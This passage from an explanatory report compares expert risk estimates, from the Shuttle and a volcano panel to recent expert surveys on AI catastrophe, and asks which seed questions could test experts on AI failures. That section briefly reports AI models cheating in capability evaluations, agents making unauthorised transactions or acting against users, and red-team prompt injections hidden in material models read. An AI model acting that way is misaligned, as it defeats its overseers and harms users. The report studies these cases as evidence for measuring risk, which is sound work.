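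The engineers did not all agree, though. For the main engines alone, engineers at Rocketdyne, which built them, gave the lowest estimate, one failure in 10,000 flights. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated one in 300, and an independent consultant estimated one or two in 100. No main engine destroyed a Shuttle in 135 flights. At the consultant's rates, the chance of that was only 7% to 26%. The record is too short to show which of the other two estimates was more accurate, so it is too simple to conclude that the engineers were right.

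Counting the failures of earlier rockets worked about as well as asking people. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 launches of solid-fuel rockets, or about one in 24. Feynman thought one in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the rate slightly below one in 100. A Shuttle used two of these rockets, so a failure rate of one in 100 means roughly one loss in 50 flights from the boosters alone. NASA officials rejected the comparison, saying that the Shuttle carried people and its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether this meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

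The engineers' rate was also about right, though nobody had identified the failure that would destroy a second Shuttle. Feynman examined the boosters, the main engines and the computers, and noted that nobody had made a similar study of the orbiter or the external fuel tank. In 2003 *Columbia* broke up because foam from the external tank had damaged the orbiter's wing. A rate based on past rocket failures can account for causes that nobody has identified.

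Feynman interviewed people informally rather than running a structured elicitation, and nobody tested them on other questions first. The case shows that experts in the same organisation can differ a thousandfold and that rank is a poor guide to who is right, but it doesn't show that a formal panel would have done better.

### A volcano and two ice sheets

The Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat began erupting in 1995 and continued for years. The authorities repeatedly had to decide which parts of the island people could enter. In formal assessments from 1997 onward, scientists estimated the probability of events such as a lava dome collapse within the following months. The organisers used Cooke's classical model to combine their estimates.

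The same panel could therefore make a forecast, see what the volcano did and forecast again. Wadge and Aspinall, who both took part, reviewed the assessments from 1997 to 2011 and reported that most forecasts beat an uninformed baseline. This is probably the closest any weighted panel has come to ideal conditions for learning, and the panel was assessing a real danger. But most questions were about events that had a fair chance of happening within a year, at a volcano that was already erupting. Good scores on those questions do not show that the panel could have told a one-in-10,000 catastrophe from a one-in-a-million one.

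In 2013 Bamber and Aspinall published the weighted judgements of 13 specialists on how much melting ice in Greenland and Antarctica would raise the sea by 2100. The median was 29 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 84 cm. In 2019 Bamber and colleagues repeated the exercise with 22 specialists for two levels of warming. With 2°C of warming, the median was 26 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 81 cm. With 5°C, the median was 51 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm.

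Satellite measurements show that the ice sheets added about 2 cm to sea level between 1992 and 2020, and the recent rate is around a millimetre a year. If that rate stayed constant, the total by 2100 would be roughly 10 cm, well below all three medians. The specialists expected the loss to speed up as the planet warmed, so this gap doesn't mean their forecasts have failed, but the medians depend on an acceleration that has mostly not happened yet. The 2019 panel also gave figures for 2050, which will allow an earlier check. Even in 2100, a single outcome of, say, 40 cm won't show whether 5% was the right probability for more than 178 cm.

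### Experts, groups and techniques

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, reviewed evidence from several fields on whether expert estimates of major accidents deserve the trust that safety engineers place in them. People tend to trust these estimates because they come from experts, because several experts took part, and because the organisers used a formal technique. Rae and Alexander examine each reason separately, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

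The evidence that experts judge risks more accurately than lay people is weak. A well-known set of studies by Slovic and colleagues suggested that experts judge risks by their likelihood and consequences, whereas the public is swayed by other qualities of a hazard. But the "experts" included a geographer and a lawyer, and differences in age, sex or education could explain the results. Rowe and Wright examined eight other comparisons and found similar problems. These studies showed that experts and lay people gave different answers, but none measured whether the experts' estimates were more accurate.

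A later experiment, which used questions with known answers, asked insurance underwriters about death rates, which they saw regularly at work. They did only slightly better than lay people. Rae and Alexander report that on questions whose answers nobody knew until later, experts were no more accurate than lay people but were still more confident, giving narrower ranges.

Rae and Alexander do think that experts have an advantage when they understand the mechanism. An engineer can calculate how a loaded beam will behave, and a climate scientist can estimate how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will raise temperatures. Neither has much of an advantage in predicting how governments will respond to climate change. Estimating how often the payment agent will fail involves both kinds of question. A specialist may know exactly what happens when a bank's confirmation arrives late, but has no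 comparable theory of what a language model will do with a strange invoice.

The evidence that groups beat individuals is the strongest of the three. In a 1989 review of experiments on combining forecasts, Clemen found that combining always improved them and often beat the best individual. This is partly because errors in opposite directions partially cancel. Suppose two analysts predict 400 and 700 disputed invoices next month and the true number is 500. Their errors are 100 and 200, but the average of their forecasts is 550, which is off by 50. If the true number is 300, both forecasts are too high and their average is off by 250, which is also the error we should expect from choosing one of them at random.

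Averaging forecasts never does worse than choosing a forecaster at random, but it does better only when the forecasters' errors fall on both sides of the truth. If nobody on a reactor panel thinks of a tsunami that floods all the generators, adding similar panellists won't correct the estimate. Discussion might, if someone brings up the missing fact. But people can't recognise a correct risk estimate when they hear it, as they can the answer to a riddle, so a confident person with a wrong estimate can be just as persuasive.

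Techniques for improving expert estimates have had mixed results. Careful wording helps, and practice with feedback reduces overconfidence. Splitting a problem into parts lets different specialists answer what they know and may let errors cancel, but the organisers can also split it wrongly. Rae and Alexander found no evidence that elaborate mathematical ways of combining judgements make accident forecasts more accurate. In maritime safety alone, one review had identified more than thirty papers that fed expert opinions into one kind of probability network. Most claimed greater objectivity or less bias, but none showed that the estimates were more accurate.

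The classical model, which weights experts by their performance on seed questions, remains disputed. Bolger and Rowe argue that seed questions mainly measure skill at stating probabilities. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward this skill. Tests on held-back seed questions give Cooke some support, but they too used questions with known answers.

Rae and Alexander conclude that nobody should use expert risk estimates as "truth-engines" to measure risk, and they suggest describing hazards and the strength of the evidence instead of quantifying them. Setting a payment reserve is a different problem from an I-beam calculation, however, and a company still has to choose an amount. That amount implies a probability, and refusing to state the probability only hides it. Rae and Alexander's evidence supports the more modest rule that an untested estimate should carry much less weight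 than a tested one, however expensive the procedure that produced it.

### What feedback can and cannot test

Weather forecasters, the Montserrat panel and engineers who estimate pump failures all succeeded with quantities that were soon measured. This lets them learn from their errors, and lets outsiders score them over many questions. Rae and Alexander argue that experience without such feedback doesn't build expertise, which would help to explain why thirty years in an industry may not make someone good at estimating its worst accident.

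Confirming an estimate for a single kind of rare disaster takes an enormous amount of experience. As a rule of thumb, ruling out a failure rate higher than 1 in N with 95% confidence takes about 3N trials without a failure. Confirming that core melts happen no more than once in 20,000 reactor-years would therefore take about 60,000 reactor-years without one. A fleet of about 430 reactors would need about 140 years to accumulate that, and the reactors would change in the meantime. The payment agent makes ten million transactions a year, so confirming a failure rate of no more than one in a billion would take about 300 years without a failure.

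Rae and Alexander cite a similar problem with safety-critical systems in general. By one analysis, even the least demanding failure rate in a widely used international standard is too low for anyone to demonstrate. An expert who approves such a system is in practice endorsing its design and the care that went into it, although the approval looks like a measurement of its failure rate.

An accident can refute an extremely low estimate, as the loss of *Columbia* did for NASA's managers, but it is much harder to confirm such an estimate from a lack of accidents. Experience can therefore overturn mostly those estimates that were far too optimistic, and one that is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction can go uncorrected for decades.

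### What the record leaves out

The cases people remember are a biased sample. Feynman wrote his report because *Challenger* exploded. Suppose experts correctly give each of forty unrelated hazards a chance of one in 1,000 per year. Over 25 years, there is a 63% chance that at least one disaster will happen. An inquiry will follow, and the experts who estimated that hazard will look foolish, while nobody will check the other estimates.

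The timing of the studies matters too. Several of the worldwide reactor estimates appeared soon after Fukushima, which by Raju's count raised the total number of core-damage accidents from five to eight. An estimate made at the end of 2011 would therefore have been about 60% higher than one made at the start of the year. Because accidents prompt people to do the calculation, estimates are more likely to be made just after the count has risen.

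Acting on a warning can also remove the evidence that it was right. If an expert says that a valve has a one-in-ten chance of failing and the company replaces it, the valve never fails and the estimate looks alarmist. If the expert had said one in a million, the company would have left the valve in place, and the estimate would probably have looked right for several years.

Some disasters would leave nobody to record them. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, describe this as an "anthropic shadow", meaning that people can only look back on a history they survived, however dangerous it was. This matters for estimates of human extinction based on the past, but hardly at all for estimates of reactor or payment failures, because plenty of people survive those and can count them.

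When events are too rare to provide enough data, near misses can supply some of it, and Beard and colleagues discuss a proposal to include them. But more data won't settle a disagreement about how to interpret it. In a dispute over laboratory research on influenza, two groups of researchers used the same simple model of how an experiment might start a pandemic, yet their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

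The Shuttle also had near misses before *Challenger*. Hot gas had repeatedly eroded the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints. On one flight, the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials described this as "a safety factor of three". Feynman pointed out that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. Managers and engineers saw the same damage, and the managers counted each safe landing as evidence that the next flight would be safe.

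## What panels have said about AI catastrophes

Nobody can check estimates of an AI catastrophe against a count of past ones, as engineers can with failure estimates for pumps or Shuttle flights. Two recent panels of specialists estimated the probabilities. Their headline figures range from 0.08% to 62%, mostly because the organisers asked about different events and dates.

### A Delphi study of 24 risks

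Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report a three-round Delphi study that ran from September to November 2025. It had 272 participants from 37 countries, 214 of whom finished all three rounds. Each had at least two years' relevant experience or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. The organisers emailed people from a database of researchers, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached others through professional networks, and let anyone apply through a public form. They could track only the first two channels, in which 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 or so, about 40% of the panel, presumably came through the networks and the form.

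The experts judged 24 categories of risk, from toxic content to weapons. Each expert rated only the categories they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each category, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. The organisers defined the levels for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

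| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
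| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

A loss of $50 billion falls between the catastrophic level and the level below it. The catastrophic level originally began at $10 billion, but people who tested the survey thought that was too low, so the organisers raised it without extending the level below to fill the gap.

In the later rounds, the experts saw histograms of the group's answers and read each other's comments, along with summaries written by a language model. The form also filled in their earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

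The experts gave their highest estimate to "dangerous capabilities", which means AI systems with abilities such as deception, weapons design or cyber-offence that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. They gave this category a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are. Weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21.0%, and 18 of the 24 categories reached at least 10%. Assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks, the experts lowered their estimate for dangerous capabilities to 12%, but they still put all 24 categories above 5%.

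The 95% interval around the 21.5% average is 16.9% to 26.4%. It shows how much the average might have varied with a different sample of similar experts, but doesn't account for the possibility that the whole group is wrong.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported this as a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm that "could kill millions". The experts gave no separate figure for deaths. A $100 billion loss, a total surveillance state or a power failure across several countries would also have counted as catastrophic.

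### Wave 9 of LEAP

The second panel is LEAP. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

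Fifty deaths is a much lower threshold than the Delphi's million. A single airliner crash caused by AI would meet it. The same survey also asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people, within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, and at 1% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by then.

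| Who answered | Event | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi experts (mean) | Catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities, business as usual | Late 2030 | 21.5% |
| Delphi experts (mean) | The same, with pragmatic mitigations | Late 2030 | 12% |
| LEAP experts (median) | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| LEAP experts (median) | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, slow progress | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.08%, 1%, 2% |
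| LEAP experts (median) | The same, rapid progress | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 1%, 5%, 10% |

The forecasts in the last two rows are conditional on how fast AI progresses. Combining them into one forecast would require a probability for each scenario. The corrected text of *Introducing LEAP* makes clear that LEAP's 23% for rapid progress is a predicted share of votes, so it can't be used as the probability of that scenario.

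### Where the gap comes from

Because LEAP put several questions to the same people, its answers give a rough idea of how much each difference matters.

The deadline has a large effect. If the 50-death event does happen by 2050, the experts see a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying 62% by a quarter gives about 15% by 2031, so moving the deadline forward by about two decades divides the estimate by four. (The product of two medians is only an approximation to what the median expert would have said.)

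The size of the event affects the estimates even more. At nearly the same date, the experts' estimates fall from about 15% for the smaller event to between 0.08% and 1% for the death of a tenth of humanity, a factor of 15 to 190. On this evidence, the choice of respondents has much less effect, since the public's 35% and the superforecasters' 70% differ by a factor of two.

With the deadlines roughly matched, LEAP's estimate is 15% and the Delphi's is 21.5%. LEAP's should be the higher of the two, probably by a lot, because its question covered more outcomes. Its threshold was 50 deaths, while the Delphi's was a million, and both panels also counted a $100 billion loss. LEAP's question also covered every kind of AI harm, whereas the Delphi's 21.5% is for only one of 24 categories.

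Part of the explanation may be that only the Delphi counted harms such as the loss of privacy or democracy. Another part may be that it didn't restrict its question to a single event. One participant wrote that ordinary mitigations would "struggle" to keep the cost of AI discrimination under $20 billion a year. Five years at that rate come to $100 billion, so a reader who adds up losses could reach the catastrophic level through millions of unfair loan and hiring decisions, without any single disaster.

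The two reports also summarise their answers differently, with Saeri and colleagues giving means and LEAP giving medians. If 100 of the 120 experts on dangerous capabilities had said 10% and the other 20 had said 79%, the mean would be 21.5% and the median 10%. Saeri and colleagues do say that their experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, and anyone can calculate the medians because the data are public.

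The panels also differed in who was on them. Everyone on the Delphi panel specialised in AI risk, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts. LEAP recruited top-cited computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, many of whom don't work on risk. Nobody can say how much of the gap this difference explains, because the panels never answered even one question in common.

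It is also hard to know what counts as a harm from AI. A reader of *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a forum post announcing the Delphi results, wondered whether the probabilities would change much if the question had covered all sources of risk. If they wouldn't, AI may have become associated with existing dangers. The Delphi results can't settle this, but LEAP also asked experts about catastrophes from any cause. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 15%, and the chance of an AI-related one at 10%. Some of the forecasters who attributed most of the risk to AI argued that a catastrophe involving no AI is becoming hard to imagine. By that reasoning, the share of risk attributed to AI will rise as companies adopt the technology, even if the total risk doesn't.

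### Do the 24 risks add up?

If 24 independent risks each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe with mitigations in place, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95^24, or 71%. Without mitigations, the chance is 93%, taking the five highest-severity categories at their published values, the other 13 that reached 10% at exactly 10%, and the remaining six at 5%. The expert panel presumably did not believe that a catastrophe by 2030 was 93% likely, because it would have made that its main finding.

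Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation. They did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. They say an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, which seems inconsistent with an appendix that says the taxonomy was designed to keep the categories mutually exclusive. "Competitive dynamics" and "governance failure" are causes of disasters more than types of disaster, so if a company rushed out the model and regulators missed the danger, the same attack could count under all four categories.

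However, correlation and overlap don't remove the problem. Whether or not the risks are independent, the expected number of categories that turn catastrophic is the sum of their probabilities, which is about 2.5 with the same values as before. If a typical catastrophe counted in k categories, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 2.5/k.

| Categories that a typical catastrophe falls into | Implied chance of at least one by late 2030 |
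|---|---|
| 3 | 83% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 17 | 15% |

The bioweapon attack fits easily into four or five of the 24 categories. A typical catastrophe would have to fit into 17 of them to bring the overall chance down to LEAP's 15%, and it is hard to think of one event that would count as a catastrophe under weapons, privacy, toxic content, environmental damage and the devaluation of creative work. So either the panel thinks a catastrophe by 2030 is about as likely as not, or many of the individual figures are too high.

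However, no single person holds this set of beliefs. Different people rated different categories, and specialists in each danger may rate their own highly. Adding up the answers of each expert who rated many categories would show whether individuals contradict themselves. It would be simpler for a future survey to ask every participant for the overall chance of a catastrophe before asking about its parts.

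### Did the scale lift the top level?

Partition dependence could have raised the figures, since an even split over five levels gives "catastrophic" 20%. An expert who believed the chance was 1%, but gave the even split a weight of one fifth, would answer 4.8%, just under the 5% that every category exceeded. The form was also poorly suited to small probabilities, since an expert who wanted to answer one in 10,000 would have had to allocate a hundredth of a point.

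Under business as usual, the estimates for very different categories all lie between 5% and 21.5%, a range of about fourfold. This kind of drift would produce such a narrow range, whereas considered beliefs about whether toxic content and cyberweapons will kill a million people ought to differ by more. But drift toward an even split can't push an answer above 20%, so it can't alone explain the figure for dangerous capabilities, which is higher than that.

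The wide definition of the top severity level could explain the headline figure without any bias. In its published instructions, MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, told experts to use the highest severity level if several types of harm were possible. Suppose an expert gives each of the ten kinds of harm a 2.4% chance of becoming catastrophic and treats them as independent. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.976^10, or 21.6%. That expert would agree with the headline figure but still think a million deaths quite unlikely. The instruction could also be read more loosely, as asking experts to judge a risk by the worst outcome they can imagine, which would push the answers up further.

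Randomly assigning panellists to two versions of the form could separate these effects. Half would use the same five levels, and the other half would see the top level divided into three by number of deaths. If the second group gave clearly more probability to those three levels combined than the first group gave to the single top level, part of the estimate would come from the form's design.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that small changes to the definitions could move a category across the 10% line. They call 10% a reference level for comparing categories, not an objective threshold, but elsewhere they treat it more like a threshold. They say that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under many risk-governance frameworks, and MIT's *Prioritizing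 the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public summary, repeats the claim. The two frameworks the paper cites there come from American agencies that manage dams. An engineer who applies such a limit knows which dam might fail and roughly who lives below it, but a figure that mixes deaths with lost privacy gives no comparable basis for deciding what to tolerate.

The ranking might still be useful even if the percentages are too high, as it was in the 1975 reactor study. But it barely separates the five most severe categories, which had average severities between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5.

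### Neither panel was tested

Neither panel used seed questions to weight its experts. The Delphi's methods include no test of any kind, and its figures are plain averages. Saeri and colleagues list this as a limitation, noting that their participants specialize in AI risk but have no record of accurate forecasting.

LEAP weights its experts so that the people who answered resemble those on the original invitation lists in age, field, employer and so on, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Of the respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement much concerned with AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Giving them less weight made no meaningful difference to the results of the first three surveys. The weights help the panel represent its field, but they don't give more influence to the members who are usually right.

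LEAP is better placed to identify those members. It has about 60 superforecasters, chosen for their accuracy, mostly on geopolitical questions. It also asks about both the near future and 2050, and ties rewards to accuracy. Murphy and colleagues want to see whether people who do well on the early questions hold different views about the later ones. Even if the answer is clear, skill at forecasting next year's AI investment may not carry over to forecasting the death of a tenth of humanity. Superforecasters also have no obvious advantage, since they and the domain experts were about equally accurate on short-run questions in the institute's 2022 tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

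LEAP's other advantage is that someone can score its answers. Wave 9 asked when the United States, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute ruled that this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models. A target question should be specific enough to allow such a ruling, which nobody could make on whether "competitive dynamics" had caused a "global breakdown of truth and trust" by 2030.

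### From the whole world to one payment agent

The 21.5% doesn't cover any failure that the payment company has considered so far. On the Delphi's scale, an unauthorised payment of a few hundred dollars is "negligible". The faulty update that sends out 250,000 payments of $5,000 loses $1.25 billion, which is "severe" but still far below the catastrophic level.

Estimates for the lower levels wouldn't help much either. The two bargaining agents that agree on a transfer neither customer approved would come under "multi-agent risks", along with every other potentially harmful interaction between AI systems. If experts doubled their estimate for that category, they might be thinking of stock markets or drones, so the company couldn't tell whether or how its own risk had changed.

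A world total also can't be used to work out the risk from a particular system. If ten thousand companies each ran one payment agent and experts expected ten serious failures a year among them, the average agent would have a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious failure each year. But that average would include both an agent with a $200 spending limit and one with access to a corporate treasury. Their risks differ because of their permissions, their safeguards and the bank's power to reverse a payment, and neither survey included questions about these. The Delphi's organisers deliberately left "pragmatic mitigations" vague, so one expert may have pictured strict licensing while another pictured a voluntary code.

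LEAP's forecast of cybercrime losses is probably the most relevant one for the company. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and the median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. That is a reason to expect more attempts to trick the agent, but the company still needs experts who know how the agent works to estimate how many will succeed.

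## Which seed questions could test experts on AI failures

The earlier examples of calibration weighting assumed that the organisers had twenty good seed questions. Questions that test someone's judgement of AI failures are harder to find than questions about fraud totals or bank outages. A seed question is useful only if the experts who do well on it also tend to do well on the target question, and nobody can check that for a failure that has never happened. The organisers have to argue that it is likely, based on what the two questions have in common.

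### What a seed has to share with its target

That argument assumes that the seed question resembles the target question in four ways. It must draw on the same knowledge, since an expert on card fraud may not know how a language model reads an ambiguous invoice. It must call for the same kind of judgement, since estimating how often an agent breaks a rule is a different task from guessing when a laboratory will build a better agent. The answers should lie in the same range of probability, because people who handle percentages well can badly misjudge small frequencies. The seed should also cover a similar period, because an expert who knows the current model thoroughly can still misjudge its replacement.

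No seed question for a rare, distant failure can meet all four criteria, because the organisers need its answer soon. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock describe this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. They suggest using clusters of early warning signs, each strongly related to the long-run outcome but only weakly related to the other signs.

One way to find such questions is to ask experts what would change their minds. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) drew 75 questions about AI risk from 24 interviews this way. But a question can greatly affect the risk without testing anyone's skill at estimating it. For example, an expert who correctly predicts whether the bank will give up its power to reverse payments next year has shown only knowledge of bank policy, even though the answer matters greatly to the payment company.

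### Five candidates

The most obvious candidates are rates of misbehaviour in unpublished evaluations. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the agency's capability tests. Before publication, a panel could have estimated the share of runs in each test that involved cheating. If the rates ranged from 1% to 60% depending on the model, an expert who had guessed 10% for every model would be six times too low for the worst and ten times too high for the best. Questions like these can therefore separate people who know the models from people who don't. The questions are also related, because more tempting tasks would probably raise all the rates together.

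Asking experts to predict an unreleased model's results also tests how well they predict change, which the payment company has to do whenever it updates its agent. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested it in simulated browsing and office work and found it significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions such as unauthorised transactions. Organisers could have shown a panel the older model's rate and asked for the newer one's. This is about as close to the payment agent as a public example gets. The developer would have to give the organisers the answers under seal, and the panel couldn't include anyone who had seen them.

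Seed questions based on counts of real incidents have the advantage of drawing on actual use. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI model evaluator METR, lists 44 cases so far in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. But these can't be turned into a rate because there is no count of the occasions on which agents behaved properly. Anyone forecasting next year's total also has to predict how many victims will report incidents and how hard METR will look for them.

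In red-team exercises, people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Gray Swan's *Latest News*, the news page of an AI security company, describes one in which 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models by hiding instructions in material the models would read. At least one attack succeeded against every model. A payment agent could encounter similar hidden instructions in an invoice. About 21,000 attempts per model, if they were evenly spread, are enough to measure success rates well below 1%. However, a determined attacker and a late bank confirmation are very different sources of failure, and an expert may understand only one of them.

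The last candidate is a controlled uplift study, in which researchers randomly give some people access to an AI model and measure how much better they do at a task an attacker would need. The answers are unusually clear, but these studies are slow and concern misuse by people, so they would suit a panel on bioweapons better than one on payments.

| Candidate | Match with the payment agent's knowledge and judgement | Range of probability | Period |
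|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished misbehaviour rates | Close, if the tasks resemble payments | Limited by the number of test runs | Current models |
| Results for an unreleased model | Close, and includes change between models | Limited by the number of test runs | Next model |
| Incident counts | Weak, since reporting drives the total | None without a denominator | Often a year or more |
| Red-team exercises | Close for attacks, weak for ordinary errors | Down to about 1 in 10,000 with enough attacks | Current models |
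| Uplift studies | Weak | Usually whole percentages | Models already out when the study starts |

### A tournament with 38 answers so far

In two of the Forecasting Research Institute's projects, people who estimated the risk of AI catastrophes also answered questions that can be checked. The larger is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which supplied the questions for the public survey described earlier. From June to October 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters made forecasts alone and in teams, with prizes for persuasive written reasons. An overview that Hadshar wrote with the institute gives the median estimates for AI.

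| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| The same | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| The same | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report that four months of argument barely moved either side. Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalled waiting more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous users. A record of accuracy might settle which group to believe if discussion can't.

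The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of those 38 were about AI. Three were about scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

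| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Jacob Steinhardt had found the same in an earlier forecasting experiment. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), results on MATH were far into the upper tail of what both experts and superforecasters had predicted.

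One surprise, the speed at which language models improved, probably accounts for the results of all four questions. Counted as a single question, they favour the experts by only about three to one. If the four were independent, they would be decent evidence for the experts, whose probabilities multiplied together are 65 times as high as the other group's.

On the climate questions, by contrast, the specialists were less accurate than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. The specialists also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than the superforecasters did. The climate and AI specialists were different people, but the pattern suggests that people who work on a technology tend to expect it to advance quickly. Seed questions taken only from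 AI benchmarks in those years would have rewarded that tendency along with any real insight.

Across all the resolved questions, forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of any long-run risk the institute examined, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Giving more weight to the more accurate forecasters would therefore have produced roughly the same estimates.

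Seed questions could still work for AI despite this result. Most of the 38 questions were about other subjects, so they fail the first premise. The scores are also noisy, which pushes any correlation towards zero. Even a strong correlation would have shown only that accurate short-run forecasters tend to give high or low estimates of risk, not that they are right to. The institute will be able to say more when further questions resolve in 2030.

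A less obvious weakness is that many of the questions could not have separated the two camps, because a result can't favour either of two experts who gave the same answer. The people most and least worried about AI showed "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage from the tournament's report quoted beneath the announcement.

Questions about how fast AI will improve also cover only part of the disagreement. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 1% under that assumption, compared with 0.225% for extinction caused by AI without it. The experts' median was 6%, compared with 2%. The comparison is rough because the later question defined extinction less precisely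 and didn't specify the cause. Assuming the same progress reduced the gap between the two groups only from ninefold to sixfold. Most of the gap was about what very capable AI would do, which scores on the MATH benchmark can't resolve.

Organisers should also compare the experts with simple rules. In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat one algorithm that assumed no change and another that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. A test made up of rare failures would have the same problem, since a person who answers "almost zero" to every question will score very well until the first failure occurs.

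### Biological risk and two opposite surprises

The second project was a 2025 study of AI and epidemics, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. In it, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 strong generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

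Most participants didn't expect an AI model to match the top teams of virologists on the test until after 2030. The institute and the research group SecureBio gave the test to teams of virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top performers by April 2025, within months of the survey.

Used as a seed, this question would have lowered confidence in the whole panel more than it helped anyone choose among its members, because most of them missed in the same direction. It also raises doubt about the 0.3% figure, since the panel's own answers, taken at face value, implied that the right figure was now 1.5%.

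A later survey suggests that people did not change their estimates that much. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists that the institute assembled after August 2025. The panel's median estimate for a very similar event in 2028 was again 0.3%. The panel may have had different members from the earlier one, and the event now included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, experts may be poor at predicting what would change their minds, which matters for any method that picks seed questions by asking them.

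The later panel had been recruited to predict the results of an uplift study. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks involved in building a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. The panel was asked how many in each group would finish all three core tasks.

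| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median forecast, whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |

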